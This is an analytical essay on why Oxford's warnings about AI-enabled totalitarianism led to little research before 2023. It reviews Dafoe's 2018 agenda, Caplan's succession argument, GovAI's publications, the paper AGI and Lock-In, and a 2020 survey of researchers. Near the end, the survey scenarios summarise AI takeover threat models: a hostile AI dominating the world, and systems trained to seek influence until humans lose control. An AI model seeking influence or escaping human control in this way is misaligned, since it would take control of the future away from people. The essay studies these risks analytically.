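# Why Oxford's warnings of AI-enabled totalitarianism led to little research before 2023

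## What did the Oxford researchers warn of between 2018 and 2020?

AI-enabled totalitarianism is the possibility that artificial intelligence will help a government or a single ruler gain and keep nearly complete control over people's lives. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) counted this among the gravest dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and its staff studied catastrophes that could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. The institute closed in 2024.

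The fullest statement of the warning came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a group within FHI that became an independent nonprofit in 2021. AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, came to the field from research on the causes of war and peace. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he estimated that almost a dozen people worked at GovAI.

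Misalignment is the failure of an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intended. In the extreme case, a system more capable than any human pursues some other goal and nobody can stop it. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, define robust totalitarianism as totalitarianism that is particularly effective at enforcing its ideology and preventing internal and external threats. It does not require misalignment, because the AI systems may do exactly what their owner wants. The contributors put the death toll of totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century at over 125 million, mostly in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and communist China. A robust totalitarian regime might never fall or soften, as those three eventually did.

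### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda for what was then a very new field. He addressed it to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, and in the introduction he named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

1. Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and ubiquitous sensors and digital footprints could shift power away from the public and towards elites, especially leaders.
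2. Great-power war, possibly nuclear. AI could tempt a state to strike first, or could make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
3. Misalignment. Developers could build broadly superhuman systems that do not fully share human values, with human extinction or some other permanent loss as the result.
4. Erosion of values through competition. Even if humanity escapes the other three, rivals may have to keep sacrificing what they care about in order to hold on to power and wealth.

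In his list, Dafoe placed robust totalitarianism in the same class as nuclear war and misaligned superhuman AI. He gave it two sentences there and left the argument for a later part of the agenda. He did not present the list as a ranking, and in his preface he told readers not to expect strong advice about which work to put first. He also cautioned that his focus on extreme risks did not imply that they were likely.

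### How AI could strengthen a dictatorship

That argument is in section 4.1, "Forms of Government". Dafoe starts from the premise that a country's form of government depends on many conditions, some of which AI will plausibly alter. He singles out the distribution of wealth and five kinds of technology: for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. If AI makes it much easier to watch, persuade and coerce a population, a government that once could not dominate its citizens may become able to.

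People leave traces when they search the web, send email or carry a phone past a wireless network. Dafoe thought it plausible that these traces, together with face recognition and systems that detect emotions and lies, would soon reveal enough about people's behaviour, intentions, psychology and social networks to make surveillance cheap and extensive. This would first strengthen whoever could use the information. He expected this to reinforce government authority, and so to favour authoritarian systems.

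Dafoe's agenda mentions lie detection only briefly, but it deserves more attention. Secret police can learn what people do and say from informers and wiretaps. With a working lie detector, they could also learn what people think, including what a minister or a general thinks of the leader. Dafoe does not develop this point, though it bears directly on how long such a regime could last.

A state with this information could monitor groups that work against it and disrupt them before they grow large. It could also try to change people's minds. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that much advertising research already studies how to make an individual buy a product or feel differently about something. A government could use the same methods on people its surveillance had identified as possible opponents or allies.

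Dictators use force as a last resort, and until now they have needed officers to pass on an order to fire on a crowd and soldiers to obey it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that many authoritarian governments fell because the army was unwilling to fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, could let a dictator repress the population without the consent of officers or soldiers. Dafoe warned that democracies, too, would become vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation".

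None of these steps requires a machine more intelligent than people. In the interview, Dafoe asked listeners to suppose that scientific progress in AI stopped and that people only gathered more data, built more sensors and added more computing power. He thought a system to monitor the public would still not be very hard to build, and he counted surveillance and "robotic repression" among the extreme risks that the technology of 2018 could already produce.

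Dafoe also thought technology could help citizens, and did not claim that AI must favour dictators. Surveillance can make officials more accountable, and cryptography can reduce the conflict between security and privacy. For example, homomorphic encryption lets an investigator search data for evidence of a crime without access to the unencrypted data. AI could also help citizens find allies, translate across languages and coordinate their votes, and personal AI advisers could make political participation easier and better informed. However, Dafoe suspected that good advisers would need something close to human-level AI and would therefore arrive relatively late, while he expected effective surveillance soon. If he was right about both, rulers would get their tools well before citizens got theirs. Both predictions are in the agenda, but Dafoe does not draw this conclusion from them.

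Dafoe noted that intensive surveillance might also be useful for verifying agreements on AI and for preventing anyone from developing world-destroying technology, a possibility that Bostrom explored in his "vulnerable world hypothesis". Institutions that protect humanity from one catastrophe might thus gain the means to cause another. Dafoe recognized this risk and, in discussing ideal institutions, called for arrangements that resist "totalitarian capture" even where safety requires some concentration of power.

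He wanted researchers to map the trends in profiling, surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons, study the potential consequences, and propose governance safeguards. They should also review the large literature on inequality and apply its lessons to AI. He advised the field to recruit political scientists and learn from them about designing institutions, since they already study how constitutions endure. He argued that people concerned with extreme stakes should care about trends in domestic government because these trends affect the long-run prospects of democracy, shape the character of the states that will steer AI, such as China and the United States, and limit what kinds of global institution are feasible.

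Dafoe left most of this work to other researchers. Section 4.1 takes up roughly two of the agenda's fifty or so pages, compared with nine for AI safety and seven for international security. The passage on repression and persuasion, which contains the point about autonomous weapons, is four sentences long and has no references. The only literature Dafoe cites in section 4.1 is on cryptography and privacy. He also remarked that questions about domestic politics are generally less relevant if human-level AI arrives within ten years. A researcher who took up the subject in 2018 would have found a plausible mechanism and a list of research tasks, but almost no work on dictatorship to build on.

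### Caplan's earlier argument about succession

There was already a chapter to build on in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays Bostrom co-edited on dangers such as nuclear war and nanotechnology (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In that chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether the short life of the main totalitarian regimes was inherent or an accident. If it was inherent, he thought, totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk.

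Caplan argues that the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure even while the two were starving millions to death, so Caplan rejects the common view that the Soviet and Maoist systems changed course because they had proved unworkable. He sees succession as the weak point, because change came from later leaders who were unwilling to go on accepting the harm.

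Caplan argues that successors lost their commitment mainly because richer and freer countries existed next door, and senior officials were the people most likely to see them. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea did, but then it stagnates and falls behind its rivals. If it stays open enough to keep up, it exposes its future leaders to demoralising comparisons. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no richer neighbours for its officials to see and no rivals to fall behind. Caplan also discusses technologies that could help a regime last, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics within the party, drugs or genetic engineering that make people docile, and life extension for the leader. In an early summary on his Econlib blog (2005), he wrote that the technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem, and the political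 danger is movement towards world government.

Caplan also estimated a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality changes the estimate much less, to 3% if parents keep their reproductive freedom and 10% if governments regulate extensively. Caplan conceded that such figures are harder to refine than estimates for asteroid impacts. They are best read as a guide to what he thought mattered, which was political centralisation far more than this particular technology.

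The chapter barely discusses AI. In a footnote, Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the first mover from keeping its monopoly for long enough. He did not go on to campaign about the danger. In another blog post, at Econlib (2008), he wrote that the finished volume had not scared him and that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

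The two arguments only partly fit together. Caplan thought that better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime, because the public was never the main threat to it. Autonomous weapons would protect a ruler from mutinous soldiers but would not ensure that his heir believed in the regime's ideology. Of the technologies Dafoe lists, lie detection comes closest to meeting this objection, since it could screen doubters out of the leadership. Dafoe does not discuss succession or mention Caplan in Section 4.1, although he does cite another chapter of the same 2008 volume, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, to support his warning about misalignment. A natural first project would have been to combine Dafoe's account of how AI might entrench a regime with Caplan's account of why such regimes have ended.

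### Later framings from Oxford

The next contribution, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), was broader and said less about dictatorship. They objected to dividing AI's dangers into misuse by bad people and accidents in faulty systems. They proposed a third, "structural" perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking schedules forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so contributed to the war even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

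This idea could have helped the study of totalitarianism. If rulers no longer depend on soldiers and officials, the balance of power between state and citizen changes before any particular ruler abuses it, and replacing one bad leader leaves the next with the same opportunity. But the article does not apply the idea this way or mention totalitarianism. Its main examples are nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict and a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber. It comes closest to the subject in a single sentence on monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy. Dafoe's undated slides in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* list "surveillance and control" as one of twenty political challenges from near-term AI, but they do not use the word totalitarianism either.

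Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguished three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to an entry on the EA Forum, he further divided dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. Robust totalitarianism is an "enforced" dystopia, which some people want and impose on the others. Dafoe's fourth risk, the erosion of values through competition, looks more like an "undesired" dystopia, which nobody wants.

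Ord's classification answers an obvious reason for setting the subject aside, which is that a tyranny leaves people alive. It puts a permanent dystopia in the same category as extinction. Caplan had gone further and suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might even be worse. But the definition and typology describe where the world might end up without explaining how AI would take it there. For that, a reader in 2020 would have had to return to the two pages in Dafoe's agenda.

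Few researchers seem to have followed up. According to the EA Forum's undated entry on totalitarianism, there is no detailed analysis of how AI might affect the risk of robust totalitarianism, and very little literature on robust totalitarianism in general. This is puzzling because the risk came first in the agenda of a group whose purpose was to study AI governance, and the group's director had attached specific research tasks to it.

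## How much research followed before 2023?

GovAI published annual lists of its work, which provide a rough test of whether research on AI-enabled totalitarianism followed the warnings. A direct study here means a publication mainly about how AI could help people seize or entrench political power. A partial study is mainly about something else but covers one part of the problem, such as surveillance or concentrated profits.

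### GovAI's publications from 2018 to 2022

GovAI's team was small, with five full-time researchers in 2018 according to its annual report. Dafoe mentioned "almost a dozen" people to 80,000 Hours that year, probably because he was also counting managers and affiliates. GovAI reported seven researchers and 16 affiliates for 2019, and nine researchers and 21 affiliates for 2020. It gave no figure in its review of 2021, the year it left the university.

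The table covers every paper, report, thesis, syllabus, essay, op-ed and policy submission that GovAI listed as its own in these reports. It leaves out talks, interviews, courses, newsletters and the separate lists of work by affiliates. A work that appears in two reports counts once, in the earlier year. The table also leaves out the 2018 research agenda because it contains the warning itself rather than research that followed it.

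| Year | Core researchers | Works | Direct | Partial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2019 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 2020 | 9 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2021 | – | 24 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 2022 (sample) | – | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The last row is only a sample of that year's output. It includes three posts from GovAI's blog and four papers that probably date from 2022, since GovAI's *All Research* lists them above the 2021 work. The other two items are an overview chapter by Dafoe and *Future of Compute Review* (2022), Heim and Anderljung's submission to a British review of computing power.

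None of the 74 works from 2018 to 2021 is a direct study. Seventeen are partial studies, though the borderline cases below show that this count is generous. The words "totalitarianism" and "authoritarianism" do not appear in any of the four annual reports.

Section 4.1, the part of the agenda on forms of government, takes up about 4% of the agenda's pages. If GovAI had divided its work in the same proportions, about three of its 74 publications, rather than none, would have been on domestic political power. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, especially for a risk that Dafoe listed first, but they suggest that a reader of the agenda should have expected a handful of studies from GovAI, not dozens. GovAI's teams from 2018 to 2020 provided 21 researcher-years in total, very little for an agenda of some fifty pages. Dafoe acknowledged in the 2020 report that "our work covers only a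 small fraction of the problem space".

GovAI did have people who could study politics. Political science and international relations was the largest category in its 2021 list, with seven entries. But most of this work was about how states deal with other states. Dafoe co-wrote two papers with "coercion" in the title, and both are about one country coercing another, not a government coercing its own population. In *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager, Elizabeth Saunders and Dafoe argue that votes for women make democracies more peaceful. That paper does deal with domestic institutions, but it is about war, and AI plays no part in the argument. So a lack of political scientists cannot by itself explain the zero, although GovAI's political scientists mostly had a different specialty.

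### Borderline cases

Some of the partial studies qualify only on a loose reading. The largest such group is four economics papers from 2021 on growth, wages, inequality and development. They cover one of the conditions on Dafoe's list, the distribution of wealth, but their questions are economic, such as how to steer new technology so that it makes workers more valuable. Without these papers, the total for 2018 to 2021 falls from 17 to 13.

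Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which GovAI first listed in 2018, is another difficult case. Bostrom asks whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world left its "semi-anarchic default condition". He discusses mass surveillance mainly as a possible protection, so the paper bears on totalitarianism mostly by giving a reason to build systems of mass surveillance.

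Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) is mainly about China's industrial strategy, but it counts as partial because "social governance" is one of the four areas whose prospects he discusses. Two of the three case studies in Baobao Zhang's 2019 article for Brookings are lethal autonomous weapons and police use of face recognition. Both are on Dafoe's list of tools, but Zhang's subject is what Americans think about regulating them. Cullen O'Keefe's 2020 report on antitrust law counts as partial because it covers when national security has affected how the United States treats dominant firms.

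Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural risks is in the last column because it has only one sentence on the relevant ingredients. A reader who disagrees could move it, but the count of direct studies would still be zero. The only publication that could seriously be considered a direct study is Ben Garfinkel's essay on the future of democracy, which is discussed below with the other near misses.

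### Work that a publication list misses

The classification is based on titles and GovAI's own summaries, so it could miss a chapter on dictatorship inside a longer work. The 2018 report also lists only what it calls some of the biggest pieces of the year, so part of the apparent growth from 11 works to 24 may come from fuller reporting.

Unpublished work is a bigger gap. In the 2019 report, GovAI mentioned that Garfinkel had written "a number of internal documents" on arguments about AI risk, many of which it shared with the Open Philanthropy Project, one of its main funders. Some of these documents may well have dealt with political power. Michael Aird (2021) of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, wrote in a draft research agenda, *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective*, that he and his colleague Linch Zhang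 had each done non-public work related to democracy, authoritarianism or dystopias. More thinking was therefore done than was published, but new researchers could not cite, criticise or extend documents that circulated among a few colleagues and a funder.

GovAI's events and its affiliates' publications add a little more. Its 2020 webinars included one with Margaret Roberts on what censorship implies for AI, and one with Carles Boix and Tim Besley on technological change and the future of democratic capitalism. In 2021 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, spoke about software that helps citizens take part in government, which is close to Dafoe's hope that technology would make collective action easier. The affiliates' 2020 publications include a survey of American attitudes to surveillance during the pandemic and a study of AI-written disinformation, both of which would count as partial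 studies. Adding them would raise the number of partial studies but leave the number of direct studies at zero.

### The nearest work at GovAI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, came out the same year as the agenda and reached a far larger audience. According to GovAI, more than 50 outlets covered it. The report divides threats into digital, physical and political security. The political section covers the use of AI to automate surveillance, persuasion and deception, much the same tools that Dafoe lists. These could help a state watch and manipulate its citizens, and could also damage public debate in a democracy. But the report surveys many kinds of attack, from hacking to drones, to help people forecast, prevent and mitigate them. It treats a dictator's use of AI as one threat among many, and does not focus on the long-term question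 of whether such a dictator could ever be removed.

In her doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung traced how control over three earlier strategic technologies (aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography) changed as each matured, and asked what this might teach us about AI. Her work is important for the study of political power because a ruler has to control AI systems before he can use them against anyone. But even if the history showed control passing from firms to the state at some stage, that would leave open Dafoe's question of what a government could then do to its own citizens, courts and army.

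The Windfall Clause, by O'Keefe and five co-authors including Dafoe, Garfinkel and Leung, addresses concentrated power through money. It proposes that AI developers commit in advance to share their profits if they ever capture an extremely large part of the world economy. Developers would commit early because a promise about a very unlikely fortune costs them little today. GovAI credited the proposal with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits. As a safeguard against domination, however, the clause depends on institutions that can enforce it, and a firm with a large share of the world's income might be able to ignore them or buy them. O'Keefe wrote another report on a related problem, the legal tools for agreements that have to survive a turbulent transition to advanced AI. The political version of the problem, in which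 the strongest party no longer needs the agreement, remained mostly open.

Surveillance got more attention than any other tool on Dafoe's list. Andrew Trask and colleagues, in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), rejected the assumption that society must give up privacy in order to benefit from data. They used the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that permit a wanted use of information without also enabling unwanted ones. Their framework has five components:

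- Input privacy: people can process information without seeing all of it.
- Output privacy: the recipient of a result cannot work backwards to the private data behind it.
- Input verification: the recipient can check that the data are genuine.
- Output verification: the recipient can check that the computation was the right one.
- Flow governance: rules settle who may change the arrangement.

In a *Washington Post* article the same year, Toby Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to contact-tracing apps for COVID-19. They argued that good design could make the apps effective without exposing people's movements to the authorities.

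This is real progress on the agenda's hopes for cryptography, but the technology is most useful to a government that is willing to restrict itself. A dictator who wants to read everybody's messages has no reason to install a system that stops him, and a democratic government that has installed one could later remove it. Flow governance is therefore the crucial component for the study of totalitarianism, and it is more a political problem than a technical one. The paper discusses how people could misuse these tools, but its worked examples come from open research, energy management and credit scoring.

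In *The Case for Privacy Optimism* (2020), Garfinkel distinguished between social privacy, which protects people from family, friends and neighbours, and institutional privacy, which protects them from organisations such as governments and companies. He argued that social privacy has increased and may continue to, and that this may make up for the decline in institutional privacy. This is a reasonable point about ordinary life, where a nosy neighbour can do a lot of harm, but it is much less reassuring about tyranny. If both trends continue, people would have more privacy from one another and less from the state, which would suit a dictator. Neighbours cannot send anyone to a camp, and a secret police force with good enough sensors no longer needs them as informers.

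Garfinkel's 2021 survey of new cryptographic technologies also belongs in this group. It examines several speculative predictions about their long-term political significance, and is one of only two works from that year outside economics that count as partial.

The other is *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), his essay for the EA Forum. Garfinkel began by noting that democracy has been rare for most of history and became common only recently. If it spread because modern economies made ordinary people's work and cooperation valuable, widespread automation could remove one of elites' reasons for sharing power. This could happen without anyone plotting against democracy, as citizens lost bargaining power and governments gradually found they could rule without their citizens' consent.

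The essay is about the survival of democracy as a whole, with AI as one important factor. It therefore counts here as a partial study, though the decision was close. If it were counted as direct, it would be the only direct study among the 74, and it was posted on a discussion forum.

Dafoe (2022) also took up this line of thought in an overview of the field, which described four clusters of extreme risk. The first was "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". He suggested that a falling share of income for workers and winner-take-most labour markets could erode the relative equality that underpins democracy, and that AI-filtered communication could increase polarisation. His short statement of the risk in 2018 had been about lie detectors, autonomous weapons and sensors. The 2022 version puts more weight on economics, where GovAI had also done more of its research in the meantime.

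These lists include no publications on some of the 2018 agenda's most distinctive concerns. No title or summary in the annual reports mentions lie detection or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

### The main exception: "AGI and Lock-In"

The best counterexample to the claim of neglect came at the very end of the period. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can do, could keep a set of values or an institution in place for an extremely long time. Their argument has three main steps.

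1. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed description of some goals without gradual loss. The stored object could even be an artificial mind that understands the goals and can answer questions about them.
2. If developers learn to build AGI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, such systems could run an institution. They could be checked against the stored original, so the institution would not drift as its staff changed.
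3. If that institution also had enough economic and military power to defeat any rival, it could defend itself against both rebellion and invasion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that it could then pursue its goals for millions of years or longer.

This bears on Caplan's problem of succession. An institution run by stable AI systems would not need heirs who share the old commitment. A dictator could leave AI systems to pursue his exact goals after his death, and lie detectors for ministers might not be needed because AI systems could replace the ministers. *AGI and Lock-In* comes closest, of everything published in these years, to combining Caplan's account of why regimes end with an account of what AI might change.

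Its scope and timing keep it from fully overturning the premise. The argument is about stability in general, so it applies to a good constitution as well as to a tyranny, and it covers how a regime could last in much more detail than how someone would come to power. Its second step also assumes that AI systems can be made to pursue the intended goals reliably, so a failure to solve misalignment would stop a human ruler from locking in his own wishes. The study was the first long one on entrenchment by AI, and it came four years after Dafoe published his agenda in 2018. It counts as direct research by the definition used here because entrenchment is its main question, but one direct study in that time is still little for a danger that Dafoe had listed next to nuclear war.

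### People who noticed the gap

Several people in the same community wrote at the time that almost nobody was working on this. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours was the most explicit, writing in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* on 23 September 2022, "We're not currently aware of anyone working full-time on investigating this possibility" (Hilton, 2022). There seems to have been little to recommend to readers, since the article's reading list has only four entries: two podcast interviews (one with Caplan), Dafoe's agenda, and an article by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on malevolent actors.

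Hilton's statement is good evidence because 80,000 Hours existed to advise people on careers of this kind, and its staff knew the small field of AI governance well. But the statement could still be true if some people had spent a few months on the subject or studied it as part of a broader job. The profile called the subject "highly neglected" but did not rate it a top priority. It put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than Caplan had, and listed the problem as "sometimes recommended".

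The claim in EA Forum's *Totalitarianism* that "no detailed analysis exists" of how AI might affect the risk of totalitarianism is harder to date, but it appears in two versions of the entry. The older version cites an article from 22 June 2020, so it cannot be earlier than that. The newer version cites an 80,000 Hours page from 2022. The claim was therefore in the entry at some point between mid-2020 and 2022, and the editors kept it when they revised the text in 2022 or later. In the older version, they concluded that research in this area was "of high expected value". They later replaced this with 80,000 Hours' rating of the problem as a "potential highest priority area".

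The sentence fits the publication lists for 2020 and 2021 well. It became hard to defend once *AGI and Lock-In* came out, because that paper is clearly a detailed analysis of part of the question. Whether the sentence was still true after the last revision therefore depends on the month.

At Rethink Priorities, Aird made a broader comparison in October 2021. He thought that there was substantially more rigorous work, both finished and planned, on human extinction than on other existential risks, "perhaps especially when it comes to the risk of an unrecoverable dystopia". He was speaking for himself, in an early draft, and he was also making a case for his own organisation to do the work. A person in that position has a reason to describe the field as empty. But his list of questions gives some independent support, because it shows how much he thought was still to be done:

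- How much would each of Caplan's risk factors raise the chance of a lasting regime, and how likely is each factor?
- What military, economic and political advantages do authoritarian governments have, and does the answer change with the size of the state?
- How differently would events have had to go for Nazi Germany to win the war, and how long might its dominance have lasted?
- Which changes in the world would serve as early warnings?

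Aird wrote this thirteen years after Caplan's chapter appeared, and the first question is little more than a request to check the chapter's main claims.

It also seemed to Aird that longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, had focused on totalitarianism or used the word interchangeably with authoritarianism. Political scientists usually treat totalitarianism as an extreme form of authoritarian rule. Aird guessed that a stable totalitarian regime would be worse than other stable authoritarian regimes but less likely to arise, and he was not sure which deserved more attention. A literature search for "robust totalitarianism" alone will find almost nothing and will miss the separate field that writes about "digital authoritarianism".

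### Research outside the Oxford circle

Political scientists, economists and democracy organisations were already studying what governments do with AI. Aird knew this, but complained that people outside the longtermist community tended to overlook the questions that mattered most for the long-term future.

Some researchers tried to measure how far the technology had spread. Steven Feldstein's index of AI surveillance, first published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2019, recorded country by country which governments used tools such as face recognition, "smart city" platforms and predictive policing, and which companies supplied them. Feldstein found these tools in many democracies as well as in dictatorships, with Chinese firms among the leading suppliers. An index like this can show that a government has a tool, but not how much the tool adds to the government's power,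 since a camera network may be badly run or a court may limit its use.

In *AI-tocracy*, first circulated in 2021, Martin Beraja and his co-authors studied whether AI helps an autocratic government stay in control, and whether the government's demand helps the AI industry. They combined records of local unrest in China with records of public contracts for face-recognition technology. Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest, and the purchases made later unrest less likely. The firms that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers.

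If the result is right, autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. That would ease Caplan's dilemma between isolation and openness, because a regime could stay strong in the technology it uses to keep its population quiet. But the evidence covers only protests in one country. Even a large effect on unrest would be little evidence about whether the next leader would be loyal, which mattered more to Caplan.

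Other authors wrote scenarios. Jack Clark (2020), then at OpenAI, imagined the world of 2025 in *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments*, written for Foretell, a forecasting project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. In his scenario, governments buy AI surveillance to fight the pandemic, and companies then adapt the systems to monitor crowds, track vehicles and map who meets whom. Public resistance limits their use in democracies, but authoritarian countries, above all China, keep using them, collect more data, attract the best firms and export ever cheaper systems. Democracies then come under pressure to follow.

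The most useful part of Clark's piece is its list of indicators, meant to help forecasters see whether the world was heading that way. They included the number of publications on computer vision, the money raised by surveillance companies, American government spending on surveillance research, and China's share of publications on face recognition. This is close to the mapping of trends that Dafoe had told researchers to do. Clark published the list with several indicators unfinished, under labels such as "pending" or "seeking suggestions". The scenario stops in 2025, with surveillance spreading between countries, and Clark did not ask what would happen to a regime over the next fifty years.

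The National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democratic groups abroad, treated the subject as a policy question. In a paper for its International Forum, described by Democracy Digest, Nicholas Wright asked how democracies could use AI without creating tools "that could facilitate authoritarian concentration of power". He proposed setting democratic rules and norms before AI and government became more closely integrated. His question is close to the one that defines a direct study here, so at least some people were asking how AI could entrench political power. In July 2022 the Endowment's *Digital Directions* (2022) warned that AI-powered surveillance presented new risks in young and fragile democracies.

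Dafoe had asked researchers to map the trends, study the consequences and propose safeguards. The outside work made considerable progress on mapping the trends, at least for surveillance. On the consequences, the Oxford literature lacked evidence from a real autocracy that the technology suppresses dissent, and *AI-tocracy* supplied it. Wright and others made a start on safeguards, mainly for democracies that want to regulate their own use of AI.

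Research had left much of the original concern unresolved by the end of 2022. The studies of surveillance did not test Dafoe's point about autonomous weapons, because the police and armies in them were still human. Researchers also had not explored how reliable lie detection would affect a ruling party. The field of digital authoritarianism mostly described existing governments using existing technology, while *AGI and Lock-In* was about a distant future in which machines could run the state. This left open how a government or a small group would get from existing technology to a machine-run state, and who would be in a position to stop it.

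## Did the priority on misaligned AI crowd the subject out?

The simplest explanation for why there was so little research is that people who worried about advanced AI worried more about misalignment. Funders paid for work on misalignment and career advisers recommended it, so new researchers chose it. On this account, the people who might have studied AI-enabled totalitarianism worked on misalignment instead.

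The explanation is that funders, advisers and recruits ranked misalignment above totalitarianism, and that a different ranking would have produced more research on totalitarianism. Several documents from the period support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, because nobody from FHI or GovAI appears to have said in public that they gave up a project on totalitarianism to work on misalignment. It has to be inferred from what people published and which subjects they chose instead.

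### What AI risk researchers believed

The early arguments for worrying about AI, especially Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, were about misalignment. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) breaks Bostrom's argument into three claims: misalignment is the source of the danger, AI will improve in a sudden jump, and an existential catastrophe is the likely result. The argument depends on the jump because it would put a single system far enough ahead to take over, and would leave its developers no chance to learn by trial and error.

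By 2019 other arguments had become prominent. AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the sudden jump but kept misalignment, arguing that human values could gradually lose their influence as misaligned systems spread through the economy. Others proposed risks unrelated to misalignment, and Adamczewski discussed three: misuse, war between great powers, and the erosion of values through competition. War and value erosion are both on Dafoe's list of four. Robust totalitarianism, the first item on that list, is not named in Adamczewski's summary and would have to fit under misuse.

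Adamczewski found that the newer arguments, including Christiano's and Grace's, were generally less detailed than the early ones, so the lack of detail was not limited to arguments about dangers from human rulers. He also thought that the risks unrelated to misalignment were rarely existential in scale, which would be a good reason to rank them lower.

This fits the crowding-out explanation, in which the argument for studying totalitarianism stayed two pages long because researchers neglected the subject. But it fits equally well with the possibility that researchers neglected the subject because the argument was so short. Adamczewski also complained that it was not always clear which argument motivated people in the field, so the priority on misalignment may have been less uniform in 2019 than it looks in hindsight.

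Better evidence comes from a survey in August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, including FHI and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, or 56%. They had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been responsible:

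- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in *Superintelligence*.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control of the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
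- One or more people or groups deliberately misuse AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The first three are all forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. Respondents therefore gave misalignment more weight than misuse, but the difference was fairly modest. If researchers had divided their time accordingly, about one person would have worked on misuse for every four or five on misalignment. Fewer still would have studied totalitarianism, since misuse also covers terrorists and anyone else with bad intentions. Some respondents, though, may have had a lasting dictatorship in mind when they answered "other".

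Clarke and colleagues did not offer totalitarianism as a separate scenario. They chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions, and for details of the war scenario they referred respondents to Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which lists war directly below robust totalitarianism. Unless they thought the misuse scenario covered totalitarianism, the three researchers did not consider it one of the most prominent scenarios, even though it came first on a list they cited.

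The respondents also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In 2023 a reader used the results to calculate that work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as work on the hard version of alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions. The respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlap, and a single kind of work can reduce several risks. The ratio of four or five to one has the same weaknesses.

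The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. The classic argument about misalignment was losing support in the same years that research on totalitarianism failed to appear. Respondents may have shifted much of that probability to other forms of misalignment, but some attention was free to move, and little of it went to dictatorship.

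### Funders and career advisers

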